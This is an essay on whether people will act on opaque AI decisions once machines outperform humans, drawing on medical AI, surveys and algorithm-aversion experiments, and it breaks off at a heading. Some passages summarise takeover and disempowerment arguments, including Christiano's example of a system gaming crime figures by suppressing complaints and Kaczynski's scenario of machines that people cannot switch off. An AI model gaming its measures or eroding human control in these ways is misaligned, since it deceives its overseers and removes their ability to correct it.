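# Will people come to act on machine decisions they cannot understand?

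## What exactly is claimed, and what would count for or against it?

A system is opaque if its users, and often its makers, cannot follow how it gets from inputs to a decision. Many of the AI systems that now advise doctors, lenders and programmers are opaque, and many people say they would not want to act on a decision that nobody can explain. One view is that this unwillingness will pass once the machines are clearly better than people.

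Suppose a doctor has a patient who recently developed diabetes, which can be an early sign of pancreatic cancer. A radiologist has read the patient's abdominal CT scan as normal, but REDMOD, a program from the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, flags it as suspicious. The doctor looks again and sees no mass. According to Mayo Clinic, the program measures hundreds of features of tissue texture, and the study's senior author, Ajit Goenka, says the signal is too faint for people to see. In a test on old scans, REDMOD caught 73.0% of these cancers, a median of 475 days before diagnosis, while two specialist radiologists caught 38.9%, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT*. The doctor must decide whether to send the patient for an endoscopy and a tissue sample because of the program's score. The case is hypothetical, since REDMOD is still in clinical testing.

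The claim is that people are reluctant to act on the decisions of opaque systems, but that they will lose this reluctance once such systems clearly outperform the best available people, and will then act on the decisions without understanding them.

Reluctance here means unwillingness to act on an opaque system's decision because one does not understand it. The claim is that this reluctance will fade, which is different from claiming that the machines are useful. If a hospital's doctors ignored an excellent cancer detector, the claim would be false of that hospital, however many tumours the detector could have caught. The claim is also purely a prediction. Whether doctors should follow the detector is a separate question, since people may well end up doing what they should not.

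### Kinds of opacity

Some systems are opaque because their owners keep them secret. A credit-scoring formula might fit on a single page, but if the lender treats it as a trade secret, a rejected applicant still won't know the reason. Other systems are open to inspection, but only by people with the right training. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) call this "opacity as technical illiteracy", a term they borrow from the researcher Jenna Burrell.

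Most of the current argument is about systems that their own makers cannot follow. One difficulty is size. Wood and Rebera point out that an engineer who could understand any one part of a large neural network could not work through all its connections, and that a retrained version may replace the model before a review is complete. A more basic difficulty is that nobody wrote the rules the network follows. They formed during training and may not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a reason.

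These differences affect what counts as evidence. A court can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, and an expert can explain a technical system to a layman, but neither remedy helps much when a network's own designers don't understand it. Public anger at a secret formula is therefore weak evidence about how people will treat a machine that nobody can explain. REDMOD falls in between, because its makers can describe the measurements in general terms but the doctor can't check them by eye.

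### Who acts, and what they say about it

The claim is mainly about people who act on a machine's output, such as a doctor using REDMOD, rather than those subject to the resulting decisions, such as the doctor's patient. These roles are often more separate than they are in a consulting room. A borrower turned down by a bank's software has not relied on anything, and can only complain, sue or vote for someone who will change the rules. People subject to these decisions could still make the claim false by persuading a court or legislature to forbid the practice.

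When a person oversees a machine, it is not always obvious who is acting. Human oversight means that a person monitors, approves or can overturn a machine's decisions. Wood and Rebera distinguish a human "in the loop", without whose approval the system cannot proceed, from one "on the loop", who watches and may step in. They warn that neither position guarantees that the person can really intervene. The overseer may understand too little or be too slow, as any human would be in high-frequency trading. Someone who signs off on a recommendation they had no means of questioning is following the machine, even if the decision is formally theirs.

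Reliance here means acting on a machine's output, whatever one says or feels about it. Trust is an attitude, and people can trust a system without relying on it. They may also have to rely on a system they distrust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental studies. Twenty of those studies used novices and only two used people with relevant expertise, so the results may not generalise beyond the laboratory.

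Software developers are the clearest example of the gap between attitude and conduct. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that trust in the accuracy of those tools fell from 40% to 29% over the same period. A forecast based only on trust would have predicted a decline in use.

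Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) puts the share with at least some trust in AI output at 87%, against 31% the year before, but this may not mean that trust recovered, because the 2026 question offered conditional answers. The most popular, at 48%, was trust "when I can easily verify the output". Only 6.6% said they trusted AI for many tasks including important work decisions. That last figure is closest to the doctor's predicament, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. (When such checking can replace understanding is a large, separate question.) Use also varied with the task. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of those who used AI coding assistants or agents did so daily, but only 20% of developers working with AI mainly used it to deploy, run or repair live systems. A single percentage for a whole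 profession hides how much reliance depends on the purpose.

### What "clearly outperforms" requires

The performance gap is how much better the machine does than the best available person on a stated measure. The gap can shrink or reverse on a different measure. REDMOD finds more cancers than the radiologists but is worse at recognising healthy people. It correctly cleared 81.1% of them, while the radiologists cleared 92.2%, according to Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier*.

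Suppose that one patient in a hundred has a hidden cancer and that the same rates hold. Among 10,000 patients, REDMOD would find 73 of the 100 cancers and raise about 1,870 false alarms. The radiologists would find 39 and raise about 770. Whether finding 34 more cancers justifies about 1,100 more false alarms depends on the risks of the follow-up tests and on how many of those early tumours surgeons could cure. A doctor who hesitates over the score may be weighing this trade-off, which has nothing to do with the score's opacity.

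Accuracy on scans is only a stand-in for longer survival, which is what patients want. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review from October 2026, describes a comparison with 68 radiologists from 12 countries in which an AI system scored higher and gave fewer false positives. But the reviewers found no imaging study showing that using such a system in practice shortened delays in diagnosis or improved survival.

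A gap between machine and human performance must also come from a fair comparison. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reported a system more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. That figure doesn't show how the system would compare with the specialists to whom a hospital might send such cases. Another possible comparison is with a doctor who has the machine's advice and may overrule it. A Viewpoint article in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, extracted in Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argued that AI alone is likely to outperform both doctors and doctor-AI pairs in the cognitive parts of medicine. Two of its four authors, Vinod and Neal Khosla, have business interests in the field.

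The physician Robert Wachter accepted that AI will often do better than physicians when given a curated set of facts. He doubted whether it could get those facts from a patient, who usually does not know which details are important. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply from Ezekiel Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler, who cited a study of 461 real visits in which AI questioned the patients itself by online chat. The AI's treatment recommendations were better than those of the physicians, who could see them before making their own. This answers part of Wachter's objection, but a doctor's work involves more than a structured chat about treatment.

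Finally, there have to be enough cases. REDMOD's most striking lead over radiologists is on scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, where it caught 68% of cancers and they caught 23%. BMJ Group's *Offers potential to shift diagnosis to early stage, treatable disease, say researchers* reports that the study had only 56 such patients. The mix of patients was also unrealistic. About one scan in seven came from someone who later developed the cancer, a far higher share than a clinic would see, and Goenka acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the program at real-world rates.

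### Preference, pressure and dependence

People may overcome their reluctance because they come to want the better result more than the explanation. If this account, preference, is right, reliance should rise with the visible performance gap. Doctors should follow REDMOD more often after a successful trial than before it, and most often on the early scans where its lead is widest. They would need evidence like a trial to see the gap, because pancreatic cancer is uncommon and a doctor who sees only a handful of cases can't learn the program's hit rate from experience. If people knew of a large and growing gap and their reliance stayed flat, preference would be the wrong account.

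Under pressure, by contrast, adoption spreads even though people still dislike the change, because rivals, employers or insurers force it. Marc Backes, a software engineer quoted in Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout*, finds coding with AI less fulfilling. No manager is pushing him to use it, but he does because he expects to be left behind otherwise. His case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is, and another engineer in the same article says AI has made his work far more satisfying. If pressure is driving adoption, use should follow competition and orders from above more closely than users' own opinions of the tool.

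If people come to act on machine decisions through dependence, they lose the skill to do without the machine or never acquire it. Reliance should then persist even after trust falls, because people can no longer do the work themselves. The JAMA paper expects AI to erode physicians' skills and gives this as one reason the gap between doctors and machines will widen. If people's skills decline, a machine could come to clearly outperform them without improving.

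Under pressure or dependence, people may still feel unwilling to act on machine decisions they cannot understand, but do so anyway. The claim is about conduct, so it can come true without a change in how they feel. But the routes to that conduct have different implications for how stable it is, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another. In 2025, developers used AI more and trusted it less, which fits pressure and dependence better than a growing preference for accurate results. It also fits a more ordinary explanation, that the tools save time on work developers can check.

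*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study of people who use chatbots in daily life, is even harder to classify. Participants kept using the chatbots after consequential failures, even though they rejected the idea that an AI could be trustworthy. This looks like dependence, but the researchers' explanation is that people felt the chatbots made them more capable, and that this feeling outweighed the errors. That would make it a preference, though not one based on accuracy. To establish dependence, one would have to take the chatbots away and see whether people could still do the task.

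### What would count against the claim

If people refused a better system for a long time, or stopped using one and didn't return to it, that would count against the claim. The system has to be better on a measure those people care about. If a hospital drops a program because it made more mistakes than the staff, that doesn't count against the claim, because the program wasn't better.

To count against the claim, the refusal must also be a response to opacity. People reject machines because of cost, legal liability or irritation, and they sometimes reject ones they understand. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes an experiment at Tapestry, a fashion company, where staff deciding which products to send to which shops received recommendations from one of two algorithms. They accepted the opaque algorithm's recommendations more readily. Being able to see how the other algorithm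 worked sometimes led them to overrule it, and they knew that colleagues had developed and tested the opaque one.

Duration is the harder condition to establish. Algorithm aversion is preferring a human judge to an algorithm that does as well or better, and *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that people frequently reject an algorithm's advice even when they know it is more accurate and the refusal costs them money. Such refusals show that people are reluctant, but it takes a record of years to show that the reluctance lasts. Because the claim has no deadline, its defenders can always describe a refusal as a delay. A fair test has to allow time for trials, training and changes in the law, and then count refusals that continue after that as evidence against the claim.

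Statements of principle are weaker evidence than they appear. In August 2026 the American Medical Association issued a framework in which it insisted that doctors remain central to patient care (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). But the association represents doctors, whose position is at stake, and a doctor can be central to care while accepting every recommendation on the screen. It would be more informative to know how often doctors overrule a system, and whether they keep doing so as its record improves.

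Not every case of people obeying a machine supports the claim. In automation bias, people accept a machine's output when available evidence shows it is wrong. The machine's superior performance cannot justify their reliance on it in that instance, and they might have followed a worse machine just as readily.

Goenka hopes to see REDMOD in routine use within five years. If the trials show that it saves lives, but doctors in the late 2030s still disregard its warnings because they cannot see what it has flagged, the claim will have failed where it should have been most likely to hold.

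## Who has argued that reluctance will give way, and how does the argument run?

The idea that people will end up following machines they do not understand goes back at least to 1960. Computer scientists, a mathematician and a law professor have argued for parts of it, and so has a terrorist. Their versions differ, but together they supply five premises:

1. Machines come to do important tasks better than the best people.
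2. The machines that do best are opaque.
3. Those who act on the machines' decisions gain by it.
4. Those who refuse lose, or someone else replaces them.
5. The ability to refuse decays.

Not every version of the argument needs all five premises. If machines do better and their users gain, people may follow them by preference. If those who refuse also lose out, people come under pressure to follow, and if they gradually lose the ability to refuse, they become dependent. Opacity creates the conflict between better results and explanation. If people could have an equally good system that they understood, they would get both.

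Most of these writers were warning their readers. They expected or feared that people would give way, and few thought this would be a good thing.

### Machines that outrun their makers

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the common belief that a machine must stay under human control because it contains only what people put into it. His main example was a program that learned to play checkers by going over the record of past games and changing the weight it gave to features of the board, such as the number of pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it, sometimes with tactics that nobody had foreseen.

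Wiener accepted that people might, in principle, come to understand any machine they built, but he worried that they would understand it too late. He imagined a bottle factory with a program that maximises output. The owner could go bankrupt from unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have switched the factory off at any time, but he lacked the information to know that he should.

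This supports the premise that capable machines are opaque, though the opacity comes from their speed, and patient study might overcome it. Wiener said less about why people would tolerate it. He came closest to an explanation when he drew a comparison with slavery. An owner wants a slave who is both intelligent and obedient but cannot fully have both, so a clever Greek slave must often have directed his duller Roman master.

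In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that large programs become opaque as many programmers add to them over the years and some of those programmers leave. Eventually nobody knows the rules by which the system decides, and people are afraid to change it because any change might break it. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, an MIT thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, Rosenberg drew a close connection between being unable to understand a system and having to trust it.

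Weizenbaum also thought that adopting a computer could be irreversible. In a passage reproduced by Edge, an online magazine, he denied that post-war society had needed computers to survive. American government and business embraced them uncritically, he wrote, and so made them essential to a society that the computers had helped to shape. This account doesn't require the machine to be better than a person. An organisation could rely on a mediocre system because it had rebuilt everything else around that system. If that is common, much of people's reliance on machines isn't evidence that they yield to superior performance.

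Weizenbaum did not think people should accept the result. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he distinguished deciding, which a programmer can reduce to computation, from choosing, which takes judgement. He wanted computers kept away from important decisions because they would always lack compassion and wisdom.

### Drift

The most complete early statement of the argument comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people and wounded many others in a 17-year bombing campaign in the United States. Two newspapers printed his manifesto under duress in 1995. Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read a passage from it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil before learning who had written it. Joy quoted the passage at length in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He called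 Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning.

The passage supposes that machines can do everything better than people. People then let machines make more and more decisions because "machine-made decisions will bring better results than man-made ones". Meanwhile society grows more complex, until people are no longer able to make the decisions that keep it running. By then they cannot switch the machines off, because they depend on the machines to stay alive. All this happens without the machines seizing power or anyone handing it over at a particular moment.

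On this account, people first accept machine decisions because they prefer them, and later because they depend on them. This explains how a series of sensible choices could lead to an outcome nobody would have chosen. But the passage assumes the performance gap, and doesn't explain why people who noticed the drift wouldn't stop partway. It also describes a second possibility, in which a tiny elite keeps control of the large systems and most people are subject to decisions they neither made nor understood, whether or not the elite understands them.

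Joy found the missing element, competition, in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec. When a land bridge joined the Americas, northern mammals displaced almost all the southern marsupials, and Moravec expected superior robots to do the same to people in a completely free market. He added that real markets are not completely free and that governments could use taxes to support people, perhaps for a long while.

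Joy's friend Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, said that people would merge with robots gradually and get used to it. The same could happen with machine decisions, in which case habit, unlike competition or dependence, would remove the reluctance itself.

### Debt and competition

People already act on many things that nobody can explain. In *Intellectual Debt* (2019), Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain argues that society takes on "intellectual debt" when it learns what works without learning why. His main examples come from medicine. Aspirin dates from 1897, but nobody explained how it works until 1995. The leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, lists its mechanism as unknown. Zittrain thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism is unknown, and he argues that machine learning extends the practice of relying on unexplained results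 from drugs to many other fields.

He argues that the machines are opaque and that the gains from using their answers are "near-irresistible". Organisations become dependent on the machines when they stop using the human judges who might have noticed errors. In one strange error, Google's image recogniser identified a photograph of a cat as guacamole with complete confidence, after students at MIT had changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

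Automated systems can also go wrong together. In 2011 one Amazon bookseller kept setting its price for a book about flies at 99.83% of a rival's, while the rival kept setting its own at 127.059% of the first seller's. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27%, and the cheaper copy reached $1.7 million. A biologist worked out the two rules with simple arithmetic. Zittrain fears that thousands of learned systems might react to one another in ways nobody could work out.

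The drug comparison is the best evidence in these texts because it describes what people do. But a modern drug has been through trials, and patients take the same compound that the trials tested, whereas an AI model that its maker retrains every few months doesn't stay the same. People will evidently do without an explanation if they have other good evidence, such as a trial, but this doesn't show that they will act on a machine's decision with neither.

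Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the problem of building AI that tries to do what people want), put more weight on the disadvantages of refusing. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he argued that machine learning is best at goals that someone can measure quickly, because it improves by trial and error, and that human reasoning will become less and less able to compete. Some states may slow their adoption of AI, but he expects them to fall behind economically and militarily. He also thinks a society might need a large, expensive effort to reduce its dependence on machines that could fail together.

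Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the fullest case that competitive pressure will overcome reluctance. They argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without a sudden leap in AI or a plot by the machines. Firms will delegate decisions to AI because it decides faster and, eventually, better. A firm that insists on strict human oversight may become uncompetitive. "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not," they write. On this view, a manager who never agrees to delegate could go out of business.

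They also try to explain why politics might not correct the process. Companies that profit from replacing people can use their profits to influence governments and public opinion. A state funded by taxes on AI profits depends less on its citizens' work, so it has less reason to listen to them.

Kulveit and colleagues make the unusual argument that people can start losing the ability to refuse before the machine is any good. If firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to pay for training in it, which the paper calls anticipatory disinvestment. Too few people may then be learning the work, which makes automation more necessary, and a performance gap between people and machines could open partly because people had predicted it.

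### Better on what measure, and for whom?

Christiano's own argument gives a reason to doubt the premise that machines do better. Reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, and a system could reduce it by suppressing complaints. The system could then clearly outperform a police force on the official figures without making anyone safer. He expects people to notice such failures and correct the measures until the systems become too complex for them to do so. The premise is strongest where the measure and the goal are the same, as in winning a game.

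The premise that users gain has a different weakness, since the person who decides is often not the person who benefits. A lender that predicts defaults more accurately keeps the money it saves. But when a doctor orders a tissue sample because of REDMOD's score, any extra years of life go to the patient, and the doctor may well face a complaint if the procedure injures someone healthy. In such cases a better machine isn't enough to bring about reliance unless someone also changes what the doctor is rewarded or blamed for.

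### Do the best systems have to be opaque?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people have too easily accepted the idea that accuracy generally requires giving up some interpretability, which is the degree to which a person can follow why a system produced a given output. She disputes this idea in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019).

Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The formula is a trade secret. Rudin compared it with a short list of rules that an algorithm had learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no new arrest for everyone else. The list was about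 as accurate as COMPAS.

Rudin makes a wider claim about tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column records something meaningful, such as age or income. She argues that neural networks and other complex methods often do no better on such data than simple ones once someone has prepared the columns properly. Interpretable models can even do better, because people who can see what a model is doing can find and fix faults in the data.

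She also gives a theoretical reason to expect this. If very many models fit a set of data almost equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. Companies may still prefer opaque models, because it is hard to charge for a formula short enough to write on an index card.

If Rudin is right, many people who face an opaque system do not have to choose between accuracy and understanding. A court could ask for the list of rules without losing accuracy. Zittrain, who cited earlier work by Rudin, was more pessimistic. He called methods that provide their own explanations "rare exceptions" and thought they were sometimes less accurate. For tabular data, Rudin's evidence is more specific than Zittrain's.

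Rudin's argument doesn't extend to today's large models. A system that writes software or answers questions in ordinary language has no short table of meaningful columns to work from, and a list of rules cannot do its job. Rudin pointed to interpretable networks for images, such as one that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical examples, but nobody seems to have built an equivalent for a general-purpose language model. The premise about opacity is therefore doubtful for credit scores and parole, but much stronger for the systems that have caused most of the recent alarm.

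REDMOD's texture measurements look like tabular data, but even if a rule based on them were only three lines long, the doctor could not check it against the patient's scan.

### Do those who refuse lose?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that competition will force people to hand over control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where errors can do serious harm. They cite a program from the health-records company Epic for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed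 doctors with false alarms.

The sepsis program shows why caution can be sensible, but nobody in that case was refusing a better machine. Adoption can also be slow and still happen, as it did when factories switched from steam to electricity. An owner who held out for steam would only have delayed the change. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree sharply with Kulveit and colleagues about how fast AI will spread through the economy, but much less about whether it eventually will.

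The deeper disagreement is about oversight. Kulveit and colleagues think that careful firms will lose to careless ones, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. Either could be right, depending on whether human review saves more than it costs. Suppose a machine gets one decision in a hundred wrong, each error costs $10,000, and a reviewer catches half of the errors. Review then saves an average of $50 per decision, so a firm that pays $20 for each review benefits from it. If the machine improves to one error in a thousand, review saves only $5, and a firm that drops it has the advantage.

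In this example, the case for oversight weakens as the machine improves, and weakens further if the machine is opaque, since reviewers who can't follow its reasoning will probably catch fewer mistakes. But if a single error could cost $10 million, review would still save $5,000 per decision at the lower error rate. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument should therefore remain valid longest in fields such as nuclear power or aviation, provided that whoever makes the decision also pays for the disaster.

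They have since clarified the limits of their view in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with forecasters who expect much faster change. They agreed that AI would no longer count as a normal technology if a very strong form of general AI arrived and spread in the near future, though they still thought this unlikely. Both sides also agreed that AI should not make important decisions or control critical systems.

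Governments and the public can also change the consequences of refusal. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, accused Joy of tunnel vision for seeing the technology coming but overlooking the society around it. In the 1950s, enthusiasts predicted a small nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, worried scientists, regulators and treaties helped slow nuclear power to a crawl. Genetically modified food looked just as unstoppable until consumers boycotted it and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds.

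John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid were less reliable on the technology itself. They thought robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old. Some of their confidence that people had plenty of time depended on these views, but their argument about society does not.

Their example of genetically modified food has also turned out to support both sides. American farmers now plant modified varieties on more than 90% of their maize and soya land. Most European Union countries grow none and have not collapsed as a result, so a rich society can refuse a productive technology for decades. But European farmers feed their animals imported modified soya, so the refusal has lasted partly because other countries did not join it.

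In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, raises a similar objection against Kulveit and colleagues. He says that their account includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down. He expects people to organise against AI, and he thinks that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that only extends present trends. But Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer that economic power would weaken the political and cultural means of resistance. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect people to resist, but he doesn't show that they would succeed.

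### Does the ability to refuse decay?

Brown and Duguid responded hopefully to predictions of lost control, arguing that a warning can lead people to prevent what it predicts. Thomas Malthus predicted that population growth would end in starvation, and H. G. Wells that technology would crush society. In Brown and Duguid's view, both men helped prevent these outcomes because people heard them and acted. But people must still be able to act by the time they take a warning seriously, and loss of skill or the kind of entanglement Weizenbaum described could leave them unable to.

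Banks illustrate how strong that entanglement can be. They computerised early, and Zittrain notes that their core systems still run on software in COBOL, a programming language from the 1960s that most universities no longer teach. In 2012 a routine update at the Royal Bank of Scotland went wrong, and for days millions of customers could not withdraw money or make payments. Some banks, including Commonwealth Bank of Australia, have paid consultants hundreds of millions of dollars to replace such systems. The replacement was still software, so a bank can reject a particular system even when it can no longer do without computers.

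## Do people give up understanding for accuracy?

Some researchers ask people whether they would rather have an accurate machine or one they can understand. Others give people a machine's advice and record whether they follow it.

### What people say they would choose

Most people say they want to understand how AI systems decide. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people who were not experts in AI. In one, 170 Americans read about real uses of AI and rated how important it was that each system be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a 5 for systems that review parole and a 2 for systems that organise photographs. Ratings did not clearly differ between AI that made the decision and AI that only advised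 a person.

Accuracy hardly changed these answers. In another of the studies, participants rated how important explanations were for four versions of an AI, which were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. Ratings were slightly lower for the more accurate versions, but averaged at least 3.72 at every level.

Nussberger and colleagues then asked 112 Americans to choose between accuracy and explainability, using a slider that ran from an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" to the reverse. Each person set the slider for five uses of AI, including allocating vaccines and hiring staff, in versions that varied the stakes and the scarcity of what the AI was allocating. On average, people favored accuracy. The average setting was −0.36, where zero was the midpoint and negative scores meant a preference for accuracy. In a larger study of 1,344 people, chosen to resemble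 the US population, it was −0.32.

Both averages are reliably below zero, but the preference was mild, at about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average). Many people must have placed the slider on the side of explanation.

Participants moved further towards accuracy when the stakes were high, even though people had rated explanations most important in those cases. But the effect fell to only 0.06 standard deviations, which Nussberger and colleagues call extremely small, in the larger study, where each person saw only high-stakes or only low-stakes versions. They think people respond to the stakes mainly when they can compare one case with another. A strong effect would have been good evidence for the claim, because it would have shown people giving up explanations where mistakes do the most harm.

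The wording may also have favoured accuracy. The researchers told participants that a more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, and they acknowledge that the word "mistakes" might have inflated people's preference for it. The explainable end of the slider also stood for an AI that was not accurate at all, which hardly anyone would want, however clear its reasons. A preference for accuracy on this scale therefore doesn't show how many percentage points of accuracy a person would give up for an explanation.

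Two British citizens' juries favoured accuracy over explanations in two healthcare scenarios, but in two scenarios outside healthcare they valued explanations as much as accuracy or more. Each jury had 18 members, who met for five days and voted on three AI systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability. They said explanations help people learn and improve their prospects, and help others find and correct bias. A rejected job applicant can use the reasons to do better next time, whereas a patient mostly needs the diagnosis to be right. Thirty-six jurors are too few to represent a country, but they had heard more about the subject than people who answer a survey online.

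A Danish survey from 2021 gave almost the opposite result for healthcare. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues asked 1,027 adults to choose repeatedly between imaginary hospital AI systems that differed in six ways. They used these choices to estimate how much each difference mattered. Whether a physician was responsible for the final decision carried 46.8% of the total weight, explainability 27.3%, testing for discrimination 14.8%, and performance only 6.6%.

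The detailed scores show that the Danes valued a poor explanation about as much as the full improvement in performance on offer. A system's appeal rose by 0.59 points when its performance went from as good as a physician's to "significantly better". It rose by 0.57 points when the system went from giving no explanation to giving one that was worse than a physician's.

The two surveys offered people different trade-offs, which may explain much of the disagreement between their results. Every system in the Danish survey was at least as good as a physician, and Ploug and colleagues say performance would probably have counted for more if some had been worse. But the claim is about machines that are better than people, so the survey tested the right range. Its vague wording is a more serious weakness. "Significantly better" could have meant one more correct diagnosis in every hundred or thirty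 more, and respondents might have chosen differently if they had known which.

The Danes' strongest demand was that a doctor answer for the result. That demand was also compatible with relying heavily on the program, because people who want a doctor to be responsible may not mind whether the doctor understood the program.

People who work with a system may have different priorities from the public. Ploug and colleagues cite a study of industry experts choosing a system to support aircraft turbine maintenance. The experts gave performance 61% of the weight and explainability 20%.

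Some people who say they prefer a human may not believe that the machine is better. In *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, Bansak and Paulson surveyed about 9,000 Americans on bank loans and on releasing defendants before trial. Respondents saw pairs of decision-makers, human or algorithmic, with figures for their errors. When the figures were the same, respondents on average preferred humans to algorithms. This preference came from a large group who believed that humans do better in the real world. A group of roughly equal size believed the reverse and tended to prefer algorithms. If that is typical, part of what looks like reluctance to follow an opaque machine is disagreement about whether it performs better than a human, which a good public record could settle.

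### After seeing the machine make a mistake

A public record also shows people the machine's mistakes. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published *Algorithm Aversion*, the series of experiments that gave the phenomenon its name. In some, participants used information about business-school applicants to predict how well each would do. They then chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's. Only some of them had first seen the model's forecasts and how they turned out.

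People who had watched the model forecast were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They forgave the human's errors more readily than the model's. Opacity can't explain why watching the model made people less likely to choose it, since it was equally opaque to both groups.

This is some evidence against the idea that people will come to prefer following machines, since seeing the machines' better results made people less willing to follow them.

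Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti argued in 2020 that people have diminishing sensitivity to error. A small increase in error feels larger when a forecast would otherwise be perfect than when it is already bad. People therefore like a forecaster who has some chance of being almost exactly right, even if they are worse on average.

Suppose a model's estimates of house prices are always wrong by $10,000, while an estate agent is exactly right half the time and wrong by $24,000 the other half. The model has the lower average error, $10,000 compared with the agent's $12,000. But suppose a client's disappointment equals the square root of the error in thousands of dollars. The client then prefers the agent, whose estimates cause an average disappointment of about 2.4 (0 half the time and 4.9 the other half), compared with about 3.2 for the model.

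On this account, people should resist algorithms most where the outcome depends heavily on chance, because even the best algorithm will rarely be almost exactly right. Dietvorst and Bharti found in experiments that people were less likely to use the best available algorithm as the task became less predictable. This matters because many of the decisions people would most like to improve, such as whom to hire or release on bail, depend on outcomes that are hard for anyone to predict.

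Seeing a machine's results doesn't always put people off using it. In *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) ran two online experiments, with 800 and 711 participants, that compared explanations with outcome feedback, which means learning afterwards whether a decision was right. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some also saw a bar chart of the factors behind the AI's estimates, some learned after each case what the couple had decided, some got both, and some got neither.

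The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (initial estimate − final estimate) / (initial estimate − AI's estimate)

If someone starts at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and settles on 60%, they have moved half the distance and score 0.5. Ignoring the AI scores 0, and adopting its estimate scores 1.

Outcome feedback raised this score by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations raised it by half as much or less, and only one of the four comparisons testing them was statistically significant. The explanations were charts showing either which factors mattered in general or which mattered for the couple in question. When Ahn and colleagues analysed the data in slightly different ways, they consistently found an effect of feedback but not of explanations.

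People who got feedback generally relied on the AI more from one case to the next. But if someone had moved towards the AI's answer and ended up further from the truth, they relied on it less in the following case. Dietvorst and his colleagues had found the same reaction, but here it was temporary, and reliance still rose overall.

The results may differ because people had different decisions to make. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked for a single choice between the model and a human, so a participant who disliked the model's mistakes had to reject it completely. Ahn and colleagues let people move part of the way toward the model's answer in every case. That is closer to how a doctor or a manager would use advice, although a doctor cannot always compromise between a program's answer and their own.

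Greater reliance did not bring an equal gain in accuracy. Participants with neither feedback nor explanations cut their error by 14.6% after seeing the AI's estimates, compared with 18.5% for those with feedback alone. The benefit of feedback was statistically clear only in the first experiment.

### Explanations that people ignore or avoid

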